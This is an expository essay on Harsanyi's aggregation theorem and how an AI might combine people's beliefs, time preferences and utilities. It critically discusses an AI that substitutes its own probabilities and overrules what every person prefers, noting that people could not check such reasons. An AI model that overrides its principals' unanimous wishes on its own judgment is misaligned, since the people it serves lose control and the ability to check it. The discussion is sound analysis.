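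The first half of this result is Harsanyi's theorem. The second half is more surprising. To see where it comes from, suppose everyone gives some event a probability of 1/2. Then everyone is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting it if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent as well, so it must also give the event a probability of 1/2. Gilboa and colleagues extend this reasoning to every other event. If their planner weights everyone's beliefs and utilities equally, it assigns each duelist a probability of 1/2 of winning and prefers that they go home. It also assigns red and green a probability of 1/2 each and splits the cake.

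### Is the average belief a good belief?

Averaging people's probabilities can throw away what they know. Mongin gives an example with an urn of many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose a tenth are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. A planner then asks each how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, which would make the total odd, and so answers 10%. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%. But a planner who knows how the game works can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even.

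Pivato and Tchouante object that the restricted Pareto condition still ties the planner to people's beliefs in cases like this. A planner who knew those beliefs well enough to apply the condition could also pool the information behind them. In Mongin's example, the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers, because each can then work out what the other drew.

Averaging beliefs also conflicts with learning. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) adds a third possibility to the duel, that the second gentleman has a better weapon. The group's average beliefs are 50% that the first gentleman is stronger, 10% that the second is, and 40% that the second has the better weapon. Everyone then learns that there is no better weapon. By Bayes' rule, the group should now be 83% confident that the first gentleman is stronger (0.5 divided by 0.6). But if each gentleman updates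 his own beliefs and we average the results, we get 72%. With the utilities in Dietrich's example, the group should favor a duel at 83% and oppose it at 72%. So the group would plan to duel if there is no better weapon, then abandon that plan on learning that there is none.

Dietrich's solution is a geometric average, which multiplies people's probabilities together, each raised to a power that reflects that person's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. He proves that, given continuity and a very weak Pareto condition, a group can both maximize expected utility and learn by Bayes' rule only if it combines beliefs geometrically and utilities by a weighted sum. A drawback is that if one person with a positive weight is certain that a pandemic is impossible, the group must be certain too, because zero times anything is zero.

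Perhaps we shouldn't expect an aggregation theorem to supply an AI's beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante argue that what a group should believe is a question about evidence, while how it should weigh people's interests is a question of ethics, so there is no reason for one theorem to answer both. They derive a weighted sum of utilities from a much narrower Pareto condition, which uses only events whose probabilities people nearly agree on despite having different beliefs. For example, two people might expect very different temperatures tomorrow but both think the probability that the tenth decimal digit will be odd is about 1/2. If the planner respects unanimous preferences in the limit of such cases, it must use a weighted sum, but it can still form its beliefs in some other way. This looks like the best repair for someone who wants to apply Harsanyi's theorem to an AI.

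### Should a well-informed AI honor the bet?

Suppose the AI already knows that the cake is red when Alice and Bob propose their bet. If it honors the bet, it will give Alice the whole cake, and Bob will have agreed only because he didn't know the cake was red. If it uses its own probabilities and equal weights, it will split the cake and overrule them both.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that we can keep Harsanyi's theorem by replacing everyone's probabilities with the AI's. The AI would then add up "ideal" preferences, which may differ from the ones people express. Similarly, if a patient wants to get well but believes in a useless remedy, we expect a good doctor to prescribe a drug that works. Pitis also notes that bargains of the kind Critch and Russell describe are worse for society when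 the AI is better informed than its principals.

But the Pareto condition was appealing because it made the AI defer to what people actually want. An AI that substitutes its own probabilities for theirs can reject something that every living person prefers, on the grounds that they would change their minds if they knew better. A mistaken or dishonest AI could give the same reason, and people might have no way to check it.

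In many cases the AI could avoid the choice by telling people what it knows. If Bob believes the cake is red, he'll withdraw from the bet. Critch and Russell's rule also updates each principal's beliefs on everything the AI observes, so it doesn't make the AI ignore evidence. The choice is hard when people have seen the same evidence and still disagree.

It then seems to matter whether people knew they were betting. If Alice and Bob have heard everything the AI can tell them and still want to gamble a cake, it could reasonably let them. It would be much harder to defend a sovereign that looked for differences in eight billion people's opinions about elections and epidemics, treated those differences as bets, and gave less of everything to those who turned out to be wrong. Few of those eight billion people would have knowingly agreed to the stakes.

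### Patient and impatient principals

People can also agree on all the probabilities but differ in how much they care about the future. Pitis describes a procrastinator with two aims, work and play, which could just as well belong to two people, Alice and Bob, who share a robot. Bob gets a utility of 0.5 from each day the robot plays, and Alice gets 0.3 from each day it works. Bob's discount factor is 0.5, so a day of play tomorrow is worth half as much to him as one today, and one the day after is worth a quarter as much. Alice's is 0.9.

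| Plan | Bob | Alice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Play for one day, then work | 0.5 | 2.7 | **3.2** |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

With equal weights, the best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the robot uses equal weights again tomorrow, it will face the same table and decide to play for one more day. It will do this every day and end up with the worst of the four plans. The inconsistency appears only when the robot adds up Alice's and Bob's utilities, since each of them is consistent.

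Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose that the principals and the AI all satisfy the VNM axioms, that their preferences about tomorrow stay the same when tomorrow comes, and that the AI respects Pareto indifference. If principals can have different discount factors, these conditions can all hold only if the AI's rewards depend on what has happened before, as well as on its current situation and action.

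The solution is to multiply each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor after every step. On the second day, Bob's weight is 0.5 and Alice's is 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day before working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68. So the robot starts work as planned. This method requires the robot to store only one extra number for each principal.

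This means that patient people gain power over time, much as good forecasters did. If one principal discounts the future by 1% a year and another by 3%, and they start with equal weights, the first will have nearly eight times the weight of the second after a century. The AI can't prevent this by sharing what it knows. A green cake would show Alice she was wrong about the color, but it is hard to imagine an observation that would show Bob he was wrong to care more about today. Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference that an AI could apply to everyone, but leaves the question open.

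Consistency also disadvantages people who come later, because whoever sets the weights on the first day decides what the AI will do on every later day. Pitis thinks that no generation should be stuck with its ancestors' preferences. He proposes that the AI gradually mix in new weights for the people alive at the time, so that the original ones fade. This would also let the AI respond if people's preferences changed. It would no longer be perfectly consistent, but it wouldn't have to procrastinate. If the old weights fade slowly enough, the robot in the example still plays for one day and then gets to work.

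## Does a weighted sum of utilities amount to utilitarianism?

Even where Harsanyi's theorem applies without modification, it tells an AI to maximize a sum of VNM utilities. A utilitarian wants to maximize total well-being, meaning how well people's lives go for them. Harsanyi equated the two, but VNM utility only represents how someone ranks gambles.

Jeremy Bentham said to add up an act's good and bad effects on everyone, but neither he nor John Stuart Mill explained why we should add them instead of combining them in some other way. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017) describes how Harsanyi claimed to have supplied the missing argument. Amartya Sen and later John Weymark replied that Harsanyi had only justified adding up something else. Mongin and Pivato warn against confusing this reply with the familiar moral objections to utilitarianism.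 A committed utilitarian could agree with Sen and conclude only that utilitarianism still lacks a proof.

### When the two totals disagree

Suppose we can measure everybody's well-being on one scale from 0 to 100. Ann and Ben are both cautious about their own well-being, and each has a VNM utility equal to the square root of their well-being.

| | Ann's well-being | Ben's well-being | Total well-being | Total VNM utility |
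|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcome | 36 | 36 | 72 | **12** |
| Unequal outcome | 100 | 0 | **100** | 10 |

A utilitarian prefers the unequal outcome, but an AI that adds VNM utilities with equal weights prefers the equal one. Raising someone's well-being from 0 to 36 adds 6 to the AI's total, while raising it from 36 to 100 adds only 4, although the second gain is much larger. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism because it gives priority to people who are worse off.

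The earlier square-root planner also favored equality, but it took the square roots of people's VNM utilities and so overruled Ann and Ben. Here the square root is part of their own preferences. Ann and Ben would each rather have 36 for certain (a utility of 6) than toss a coin for 100 or 0 (an expected utility of 5). If the coin decided which of them got 100, both would prefer to have 36 each, and the AI would agree. A utilitarian planner, who adds up well-being, would violate the Pareto condition by tossing the coin, since the total is 100 however it lands but only 72 if each has 36.

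Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that, under the theorem, the planner's attitude to inequality depends on people's attitude to risk. If people are neutral about risks to their well-being, their VNM utility increases linearly with well-being and the planner is a utilitarian. If they are averse to such risks, the planner is a prioritarian. If they enjoy them, the planner favors whoever is already better off.

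The problem is worse because people differ in how cautious they are. Suppose Ben is neutral about risk and has a VNM utility of one tenth of his well-being, while Ann's is still the square root of hers. Raising Ann from 0 to 36 now adds 6 to the sum, but doing the same for Ben adds only 3.6. We could adjust the weights to make these two gains count equally, but then other gains of equal size would add different amounts to the sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. They show that, given the theorem, everyone's utility must depend on well-being in the same way, apart from a constant. An AI that derived people's utilities from their actual choices would rarely find that they meet this condition.

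### Sen's and Weymark's objections

Sen (1976), in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, illustrates the objection with an imaginary conversation. One speaker asks another to put numbers on the welfare of two people in two states of society, x and y. The second speaker gives numbers with a higher total in y but recommends x anyway. Later we learn the second speaker's VNM utilities, which come from hypothetical gambles about which person to be.

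| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in x | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Welfare in y | 0 | 10 | **10** |
| VNM utility in x | 4 | 7 | **11** |
| VNM utility in y | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The VNM utilities add up to the right recommendation because they already include the speaker's concern about distribution. The first speaker is relieved to find that the second is a utilitarian, at least about VNM utilities. Sen's point is that this is a very small victory for utilitarianism. He agrees that it would be "grotesque" to apply a nonlinear formula to VNM utilities, but people who want social welfare to be nonlinear in individual welfare may not mean VNM utilities by "individual welfare". He wanted an argument for utilitarianism to start "somewhat more distant from the ultimate destination."

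Weymark's objection concerns the sum itself. The VNM axioms are only about which lotteries people prefer, and we can represent those preferences in many ways. For example, we could assign each lottery the amount of certain well-being that Ann would accept in its place. For the coin toss between 100 and 0, this is 25, because the square root of 25 is 5, the toss's expected utility. These new numbers rank all lotteries exactly as Ann does, but they aren't expected utilities. The AI that used to add people's utilities now adds the square roots of the new numbers and makes all the same choices. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Weymark's 1991 conclusion that "no significance should be attached to the linearity or non-linearity" of the formula.

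This doesn't affect the theorem, which is explicitly about VNM utilities. But it means that anyone who sees moral significance in the sum must explain what is special about the VNM scale. According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, much of the economics literature assumes that VNM utilities are the correct measure of well-being.

### Do gambles show how much people care?

Harsanyi thought that Sen was quibbling about words. In a reply that Greaves quotes, he called Sen's proposal a "camouflage operation" in which we would always maximize a weighted sum of VNM utilities, as good utilitarians should, but refuse to call those utilities a measure of welfare. Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, which was that a good utilitarian might not maximize this sum.

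A better reply is that people's attitudes to risk show how strongly they prefer one thing to another. John Broome explains the idea in a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, 2008). If someone is only just willing to accept two chances of a loss for one chance of a gain, it is natural to conclude that the gain matters twice as much to them as the loss. By the same reasoning, since Ann is indifferent between 25 and a coin toss for 100 or 0, the step from 0 to 25 matters as much to her as the step from 25 to 100.

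The strength of a preference is hard to measure in any other way. The philosopher R. M. Hare seems to have thought of it as something we feel. Broome objects that he would prefer a salary of £120,000 to one of £119,950, and £119,950 to £119,900, but doesn't have time to feel either preference.

In another chapter of the same book, John Roemer describes someone whose choices between gambles are a poor guide to her welfare. Alicia cares only about her own welfare, which is the square root of her money. But the prospect of a lottery cheers her up so much that a lottery gives her the same welfare as its average prize would. A coin toss for $100 or nothing is therefore as good for her as $50. She always chooses the lottery with the higher average prize, so her VNM utility is her money in dollars.

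Suppose an AI has to divide $100 between two people like Alicia. Adding VNM utilities makes it indifferent between giving one of them everything and giving them $50 each. But the first option produces a total welfare of 10, and the second about 14. The AI's mistake is to use numbers from situations in which Alicia was excited about a lottery in a situation without one.

We could reply that the excitement is part of the outcome, so winning $100 is different from being handed $100. Broome answered Diamond's kidney example the same way, and both replies have the drawback of requiring preferences about impossible lotteries.

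Harsanyi's reply therefore needs two extra premises. The first is that people's attitudes to risk reflect only how much the possible outcomes matter to them, not a separate love or fear of gambling. The second is that how much an outcome matters to someone equals how good it is for them, which is false of anyone who makes sacrifices for other people.

### What could "twice as good" mean?

Broome focuses on a premise he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. It holds that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if it gives them at least as much expected well-being. If this is true, well-being is itself a VNM utility for the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person. Since two VNM utilities for the same ranking can differ only in their zero and unit, Harsanyi's sum becomes a weighted sum of well-being.

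Bernoulli's hypothesis seems false. It implies that a guaranteed life with a well-being of 50 is exactly as good for Ann as a coin toss between lives with 100 and 0. Many people would say the guaranteed life is better, and Broome himself considers the hypothesis implausible on the face of it.

But this objection depends on our already knowing what a well-being of 50 is, and Broome doubts that we do. We can often tell that one life is better than another, but he thinks we have no clear idea of *how much* better until we choose a way to measure it. Gambles can provide such a measure. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report his comparison with a pair of scales. If an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good as an apple, it is as though a banana and a coconut in one pan balanced two apples in the other. The apple's value is then, by definition, halfway between the values of the other two.

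On this view, we described Ann wrongly in our example. The level we labeled 25 is as good for her as a coin toss between the best and worst levels, so we should have labeled it 50. She can be cautious about money or years of life, but not about well-being.

Weymark returned to the question in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005). He accepted Broome and Mathias Risse's point that expected utility theory includes the operation of mixing lotteries as well as a ranking, which he and Sen had both ignored. But he didn't think this gave us a compelling moral reason to measure people's good in this way. He also found that a second proposal of Broome's relied on comparisons of preference strength, which the VNM axioms don't supply.

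This seems right. Gambles give us a consistent scale, but so might other methods, and we need a separate reason to use this one when deciding who gets what. Broome's reply also changes the subject of the theorem from what people prefer to what is good for them. He does this deliberately, since he thinks Harsanyi's formal arguments work better without assuming that preferences determine a person's good.

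### Could a utilitarian disagree with Harsanyi's sum?

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen without defining well-being in terms of gambles. They imagine a utilitarian who already has a measure of well-being independent of risk and ranks sure outcomes by its total. They assume that people prefer sure outcomes that give them more well-being, but not that VNM utility is proportional to it. Their key premise, Assumption H, is that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

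Surprisingly, this is enough to bring the two scales together. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must follow a weighted sum of VNM utilities. Suppose one unit of well-being moves from Ben, who drops from 50 to 49, to Ann. Total well-being stays the same, so the utilitarian is indifferent, and Ann's weighted gain in VNM utility must equal Ben's weighted loss. But Ben's loss is the same wherever Ann started. She must therefore gain as much VNM utility by going from 10 to 11 as by going from 90 to 91. The same holds for smaller steps, so Ann's VNM utility rises in a straight line with her well-being. (Fleurbaey and Mongin's own proof is more general, but it also needs people's levels of well-being to vary fairly independently.)

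So any other planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions must maximize a weighted sum of well-being, even without having heard of utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that the weights may be unequal. They claim only to have answered Sen's objection, not to have shown that utilitarianism is true.

Ann and Ben's VNM utilities are again the square roots of their well-being. The utilitarian is indifferent about which of them gets 100 and which gets 0, so any weights on their VNM utilities would have to be equal. With equal weights, giving each of them 36 has a higher weighted sum than giving one 100 and the other 0, but the utilitarian ranks it lower because it has less total well-being. No weights match the utilitarian's ranking, so Assumption H is false in this case.

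Assumption H works by excluding cases like Sen's. Fleurbaey and Mongin say that Harsanyi couldn't consistently reject it, because he thought all social preferences should meet these conditions. They accept that someone who doubts the VNM axioms or the Pareto condition might reject it. A utilitarian who thinks people are too cautious about their own well-being has this kind of doubt, and would toss the coin for 100 and 0 even though both Ann and Ben would rather have 36. The argument therefore works only against utilitarians who want to respect unanimous preferences under risk.

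### Is the dispute only about a word?

Greaves calls the whole dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup." She rejects the assumption, shared by Sen, Fleurbaey and Mongin, that well-being was already a definite quantity, which VNM utility could match or fail to match. People moving cubic boxes through doorways all know what it means for one box to be bigger than another. But they can't say whether a box that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide until they decide whether this means twice the side length, face area or volume. Greaves thinks that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. On this account, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning rather than confusing VNM utility with well-being, and then showed that utilitarianism was true in that sense if his other premises were.

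Greaves holds that such definitions mustn't make false anything that was already clearly true. For example, $100 clearly does more for someone who can barely afford food than for someone who is comfortable. Suppose a poor man would bet the $100 he needs for food on an even chance of winning $90. If we take his VNM utilities from this choice, the extra $90 would improve his life more than losing the $100 would harm it. Greaves can reply that the bet is bad for him whatever he prefers, because her version of the theorem ranks lotteries by how good they are for each person. This reply isn't available if an AI learns utilities only from people's choices.

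There are also other ways to make the word precise. Health economists sometimes ask people to trade quality of life against time. Suppose Ann thinks two years with a bad knee are as good as one in full health. If full health is worth 1 and death 0, a year with a bad knee is worth 0.5 by this method. But suppose she would accept an operation that either cured or killed her only if the chance of a cure were at least 90%. Life with a bad knee is then worth 0.9 on the VNM scale. Curing her knee is worth 0.5 by the first method and 0.1 by the second, which could easily decide whether she or Ben gets treated.

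Neither method is neutral. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the time method assumes that the well-being in a life is the sum of the well-being in its years. They list several other methods, including counting the smallest differences in pleasure a person can notice and comparing the value of one change with that of another. Greaves argues that the VNM scale fits ordinary talk better than a purely physical measure, such as the firing rate of some kind of neuron, because it at least reflects how much a change matters. That is a reason to prefer the VNM scale to neuron firing rates, but less obviously to Ann's judgment about years.

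If Greaves is right, Fleurbaey and Mongin's extra measure of well-being is "just so much uninterpreted mathematics," and Sen's objection doesn't refer to a definite quantity either. If Greaves is wrong and well-being is a definite quantity, Harsanyi needs something like Assumption H. Greaves accepts that even on her account, the theorem supports only a *weighted* sum of well-being.

### What the dispute changes for an AI

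Designers can ignore this question if they only want an AI that satisfies the VNM axioms and never overrules a unanimous preference. By the theorem, such an AI must maximize a weighted sum of VNM utilities. The designers still have to choose the weights, but the AI's decisions will be the same whether or not anyone calls the result utilitarian.

Designers who claim that their AI maximizes human welfare can't ignore this question. In the first example, the AI chose an option with a total well-being of 72 when it could have chosen one with 100, even though it followed Ann's and Ben's preferences perfectly and raised its own score. A company that pointed to this score as proof that people were better off would be assuming Bernoulli's hypothesis or something very like it. The company could defend that assumption or openly define welfare as VNM utility, but most people who heard that a machine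 was maximizing their welfare wouldn't realize that "welfare" referred to their attitude to gambles.

The designers might instead measure well-being directly, for example by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, and tell the AI to add up the answers. This could be a good goal, but to support it with Harsanyi's theorem, they would need evidence that people rank gambles by the average satisfaction each would bring. If people are more cautious than that, the AI will sometimes reject what everyone prefers, as the utilitarian did when tossing a coin for Ann and Ben.

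Broome's version of the theorem would let an AI add up people's good, but the AI would then have to do what is better for people instead of respecting their preferences. If everyone wanted something that was bad for all of them, it would have to refuse.

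## Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

Whether an AI adds up people's VNM utilities or some other measure of their well-being, the result depends on each person's scale, as the holiday example showed. The earlier outcomes A (1 for Ann and 0 for Ben), B (the reverse) and C (0.4 each) have totals of 1, 1 and 0.8. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 10, the totals become 10, 1 and 4.4, so A now has the highest total even though Ann's preferences haven't changed.

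A weight of 10 on Ann's utility is meaningless without a unit for that utility, just as a hotel price of 10 is meaningless without a currency. An AI therefore can't follow an instruction to weight everyone equally until each person's utility has a unit.

The objection about utility monsters has the same gap because, as Demski points out, we can't define a utility monster without a common scale. If we multiply Ann's utilities by a million, she becomes a monster, and if we divide them by a million again, she stops being one. So anyone who worries about utility monsters already thinks that some comparisons of utility between people make sense.

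The utility comparisons a planner can make also limit the rules it can use. Hall and colleagues list the rules that work for any combination of utilities, satisfy weak Pareto, rank any two outcomes using only people's utilities from those two, and do not change abruptly when utilities change slightly.

| What the planner can compare between people | Which rules remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Copying one person's preferences |
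| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Maximin, if the rule also treats people alike and never objects to transfers from better-off to worse-off people |
| Sizes of gains and losses | A weighted sum |
| Gains, losses and levels | The average, adjusted for inequality (if the rule treats people alike) |

Even when each person's utility is measured on a separate scale, a planner can avoid dictatorship if it may also use a fixed benchmark that is worse for everyone than any other available outcome. It can then apply the Nash rule that John favored, with this benchmark as the default. Hall and colleagues apply this to a grid operator that must reject some of the power from solar panel owners. If the operator knows how much each owner loses per unit of rejected power, it can minimize the total loss. If owners differ in ways it can't check, Hall and colleagues suggest the Nash rule, with the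 rejection of all power as the benchmark.

### Is there anything to compare?

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that evidence could not settle which of two people had greater satisfaction. He told of an official in India who tried to explain Bentham's utilitarianism to a Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view but didn't see how to refute it scientifically. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as economists admitted this was an ethical assumption. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) cites Robbins among the sources of a broad consensus that any systematic comparison needs external value judgments.

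The philosopher Daniel Hausman extended the skeptical argument by taking literally the slogan that utility just represents preference, according to *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, an online summary. A person's utility is then only a position in that person's ranking, and there is no other quantity that Ira could have more of than Jill. But most moral theories need to compare what is good for different people, so Hausman treats this as a problem for the view that a person's good is the satisfaction of their preferences. The view that well-being is pleasure has less trouble, since it seems obvious that a person watching a favorite television show is having a better time than a person being tortured.

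A common reply to skeptics is that people are built alike. *How do you do interpersonal comparisons of the degree of desire?*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, compares the question to the problem of other minds. We infer that other people have inner lives because they resemble us, and the same resemblance makes it likely that two people who have gone 24 hours without water want a drink about equally. One desire that two people hold equally strongly is enough to put their other desires on a common scale. If Alice and Bob want x equally, Alice wants y twice as much as x, and Bob wants y four times as much as x, then Bob wants y twice as much as Alice does.

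The result depends on which desire we assume they share. If we had assumed that Alice and Bob want y equally, Bob would want x half as much as Alice does, and we can't tell from their preferences which assumption is right. Similarity is a good reason to doubt the Brahmin's factor of ten, but it helps much less in deciding whether Ann's weight should be 0.9 or 1.1. That difference could easily change what an AI does when a decision is close.

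### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi proposed a way to make these comparisons in 1953, two years before the aggregation theorem. Imagine an observer who has to choose between outcomes without knowing which member of the group they will be, and who has the same chance of being each. In becoming Ben, the observer would take on Ben's tastes as well as his circumstances. If v(i, x) is the observer's VNM utility for being person i in outcome x, then with n people the observer should maximize

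V(x) = (1/n)v(1, x) + (1/n)v(2, x) + … + (1/n)v(n, x).

Each person's utility has a weight of 1/n because the observer has a 1/n chance of being that person. The common scale comes from the observer's preferences about living as different people, which philosophers call extended preferences. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) examines them as a reply to the objection that preference theories of well-being can't make sense of comparisons between people.

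In the holiday example, Ann's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 0.75 and 1, and Ben's are 1, 0.5 and 0. The observer accepts each person's own ranking of lotteries, but has to decide how the two scales fit together. Suppose being Ann in Amsterdam is exactly as bad as being Ben in Cardiff, and call both 0. Being Ben in Amsterdam is 1. One observer thinks being Ann in Cardiff is only as good as an even chance of being Ben in Amsterdam or Ben in Cardiff. Ann's scale then runs from 0 to 0.5, and Amsterdam has the highest average utility. A second observer thinks being Ann in Cardiff is three times as good as being Ben in Amsterdam. Ann's scale then runs from 0 to 3, and Cardiff has the highest average.

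Both observers are impartial and give Ann and Ben equal chances, so the argument gives a single answer only if all observers share the same extended preferences. Mongin (2001), in *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, identifies this as one of the argument's most problematic assumptions and finds that without it, each observer has a different weighted formula. One defense is that the same laws of psychology shape everyone's tastes, so observers who understood those laws would agree. That might produce a single formula, but not necessarily one that weights everyone equally.

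It is also unclear how the observer could form such preferences. Harsanyi thought we do it by empathy, imagining ourselves in other people's positions. Matthew Adler's *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (2014) criticizes this account. If I imagine Ben's holiday while keeping some of my own tastes, I learn partly about myself. But if I take on all of Ben's tastes and keep none of my own, it is hard to say whose preference decides between being Ben and being Ann.

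The equal chances are a separate problem, because an observer who knows nothing about who they will be might refuse to assign any probabilities at all. Gajdos and Kandil (2007), in *The ignorant observer*, represent this ignorance by the set of all possible probabilities. Under their most restrictive conditions, the observer uses a mixture of Harsanyi's average and the philosopher John Rawls's maximin rule. Gajdos and Kandil conclude that we can't choose between Harsanyi and Rawls on grounds of impartiality.

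Grant and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, distinguish a lottery over who the observer will be from a lottery over what will happen. In the kidney example, an observer with an even chance of being Ann or Ben has a half chance of getting the kidney whether the hospital gives it to Ann or tosses a coin. Harsanyi's observer treats both kinds of lottery alike and so is indifferent between the two policies. Grant and colleagues show that an observer who distinguishes the two kinds of lottery can care about fairness and about people's different attitudes to risk, but may no longer be a utilitarian in Harsanyi's sense.

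### Rough comparisons

Sen argued in 1970 that comparisons of utility between people can be partial, falling between exact and none. His example is Nero, who enjoyed playing the fiddle while Rome burned. We can judge that Nero's pleasure didn't outweigh the suffering of all the other Romans without knowing exactly how his unit of utility compares with anyone else's. But we do need some limit on how much each person's scale can vary, because without one we could multiply Nero's utilities until his pleasure came out larger. If the fire takes one unit from each of 1,000 people and gives Nero one unit, it is a net loss as long as Nero's unit is worth less than 1,000 times the average of theirs.

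On this approach, called partial comparability, a planner accepts a range of exchange rates and ranks x above y only if x has the higher total at every rate in the range. The holiday planner who accepted any weight for Ann from 0.8 to 1.25 times Ben's used this method. With that range, a planner choosing among A, B and C can rule out C but can't choose between A and B. With a range of 0.5 to 2, it can't rule out C either, because C beats A by 0.6 to 0.5 when Ann's weight is 0.5 and beats B by 1.2 to 1 when it is 2. No two of the three options can then be ranked.

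The limits of the range, 0.8 and 1.25, need as much defense as an exact rate of 1 would, and a planner that set them slightly wider might no longer be able to reject C. But partial comparability helps people who disagree about exchange rates find out which decisions depend on their disagreement. A sovereign could make the other decisions without waiting for them to agree.

### A unit that everyone shares

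Caradonna and Raines look for a common unit outside people's minds. In their simplest example, there are two goods, and each person's utility is the amount they have of the first plus some personal function of the amount they have of the second. Giving anyone one more unit of the first good adds exactly 1 to their utility, so we can measure everyone's utility in units of that good.

They generalize this to changes that needn't involve a physical good. Let φₜ(x) be what we get by adding t units of some change to an outcome or lottery x. Adding 0 units must leave x as it was, and adding 2 units and then 3 must be the same as adding 5. Caradonna and Raines call such a family of changes a virtual commodity. People's utilities are interpersonally comparable, by their definition, if there is one virtual commodity such that

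uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every x and every t that is possible. In other words, the same change has to add the same number to everyone's utility, wherever they start.

We can define such a unit in a conflict like Ann and Ben's. Suppose we move some probability to Bangkok, taking 70% of it from Cardiff and 30% from Amsterdam. Each unit of probability moved raises Ann's expected utility by 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05 and Ben's by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. To make this change count as one unit for both, we divide Ann's utilities by 0.05 and Ben's by 0.2, and then we can add them. But we could have taken the probability from the two cities in other proportions, which would have given us different numbers to divide by.

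| Share taken from Cardiff | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Total for Amsterdam | Total for Bangkok | Total for Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.05 | **20** | 13.75 | 5 |
| 62.5% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 8 | **10** | 8 |
| 70% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5 | 17.5 | **20** |

All three rows meet the definition, and each city wins in one of them. We could get any ratio of positive weights by varying the proportions further. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge this, explaining that Harsanyi's weights are indeterminate because many units are valid, and that choosing one takes further economic or ethical considerations.

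In their second result, Caradonna and Raines prove that, once we have a unit, a planner who meets four conditions must add up people's utilities. The conditions are that the planner uses only comparisons that the unit supports, satisfies strong Pareto, treats people alike, and ranks any two options only by people's utilities from those two. They quote Arrow, who had "no objection to adding them up if there's something to add," but doubted that there were any such quantities.

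They also show that three well-known rules differ only in the unit they use to measure each person's utility. Suppose Ann and Ben will share a holiday budget of $0, $500 or $1,000. If we set each person's utility at 0 for $0 and 1 for $1,000, Ann's utility for $500 is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.4. Ann would therefore give up a sure $500 for a gamble between $1,000 and $0 only if the chance of $1,000 were more than 80%, while Ben would need a chance of just over 40%.

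| Change that counts as one unit for everyone | Resulting rule | Chance of $1,000 that is as good as $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving probability from $0 to $500 | Harsanyi's sum, with Ann's weight half of Ben's | 53% |
| Moving probability from $0 to $1,000 | Relative utilitarianism | 60% |
| Multiplying the chance of every prize except $0 by the same factor | Nash rule | 57% |

In the first row, Ann gets the smaller weight because the move to $500 raises her expected utility twice as much as Ben's. In the second row, the move from worst to best raises both people's utilities by the same amount, so utilities that run from 0 to 1 already share a unit, and relative utilitarianism adds them. In the third row, multiplying the chances by 1.1 also multiplies each person's expected utility by 1.1. To count equal percentage gains equally, we must add the logarithms of people's utilities, which ranks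 options in the same order as the product of the utilities.

Caradonna and Raines prove that, if a group's preferences are varied enough, the only other possibilities are formulas that combine the two types, one based on VNM utilities and the other on their logarithms. This partly answers Weymark's objection that nothing is special about the VNM scale, because most other ways of numbering the same preferences can't share a unit across people.

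Some groups have no common unit. A unit has to be something that everyone wants more of, so there must be at least one change that everyone prefers. If a third traveler's preferences were exactly the opposite of Ann's, every change that pleased Ann would displease the third traveler, and the unit could not be defined. Mennen's version of Harsanyi's theorem needs a similar assumption. Mennen replies that even bitter enemies usually have some wish in common, which applies here too.

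Money, the obvious candidate for a unit, doesn't always qualify. Caradonna and Raines describe three households with different tastes and two price increases, each on a different good, that raise the same revenue. Economists often measure a household's welfare by the income it would need, at some fixed prices, to be as well off as it is. When these amounts are added up, raising the price of the second good causes a smaller loss (1.31) than raising the price of the first (1.55). But money fails as a unit here because no single change adds the same amount to all three households' figures. An equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes works as a unit, and using it reverses the ranking, with a loss of 0.65 for the first good and 0.88 for the second.

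So we can use the definition to detect a sum that has no consistent unit, but not to determine who cares more. Caradonna and Raines say they don't claim to measure what anyone feels. The Brahmin could accept all their theorems and still choose a unit that gives his own utilities ten times the weight.

### What choices reveal

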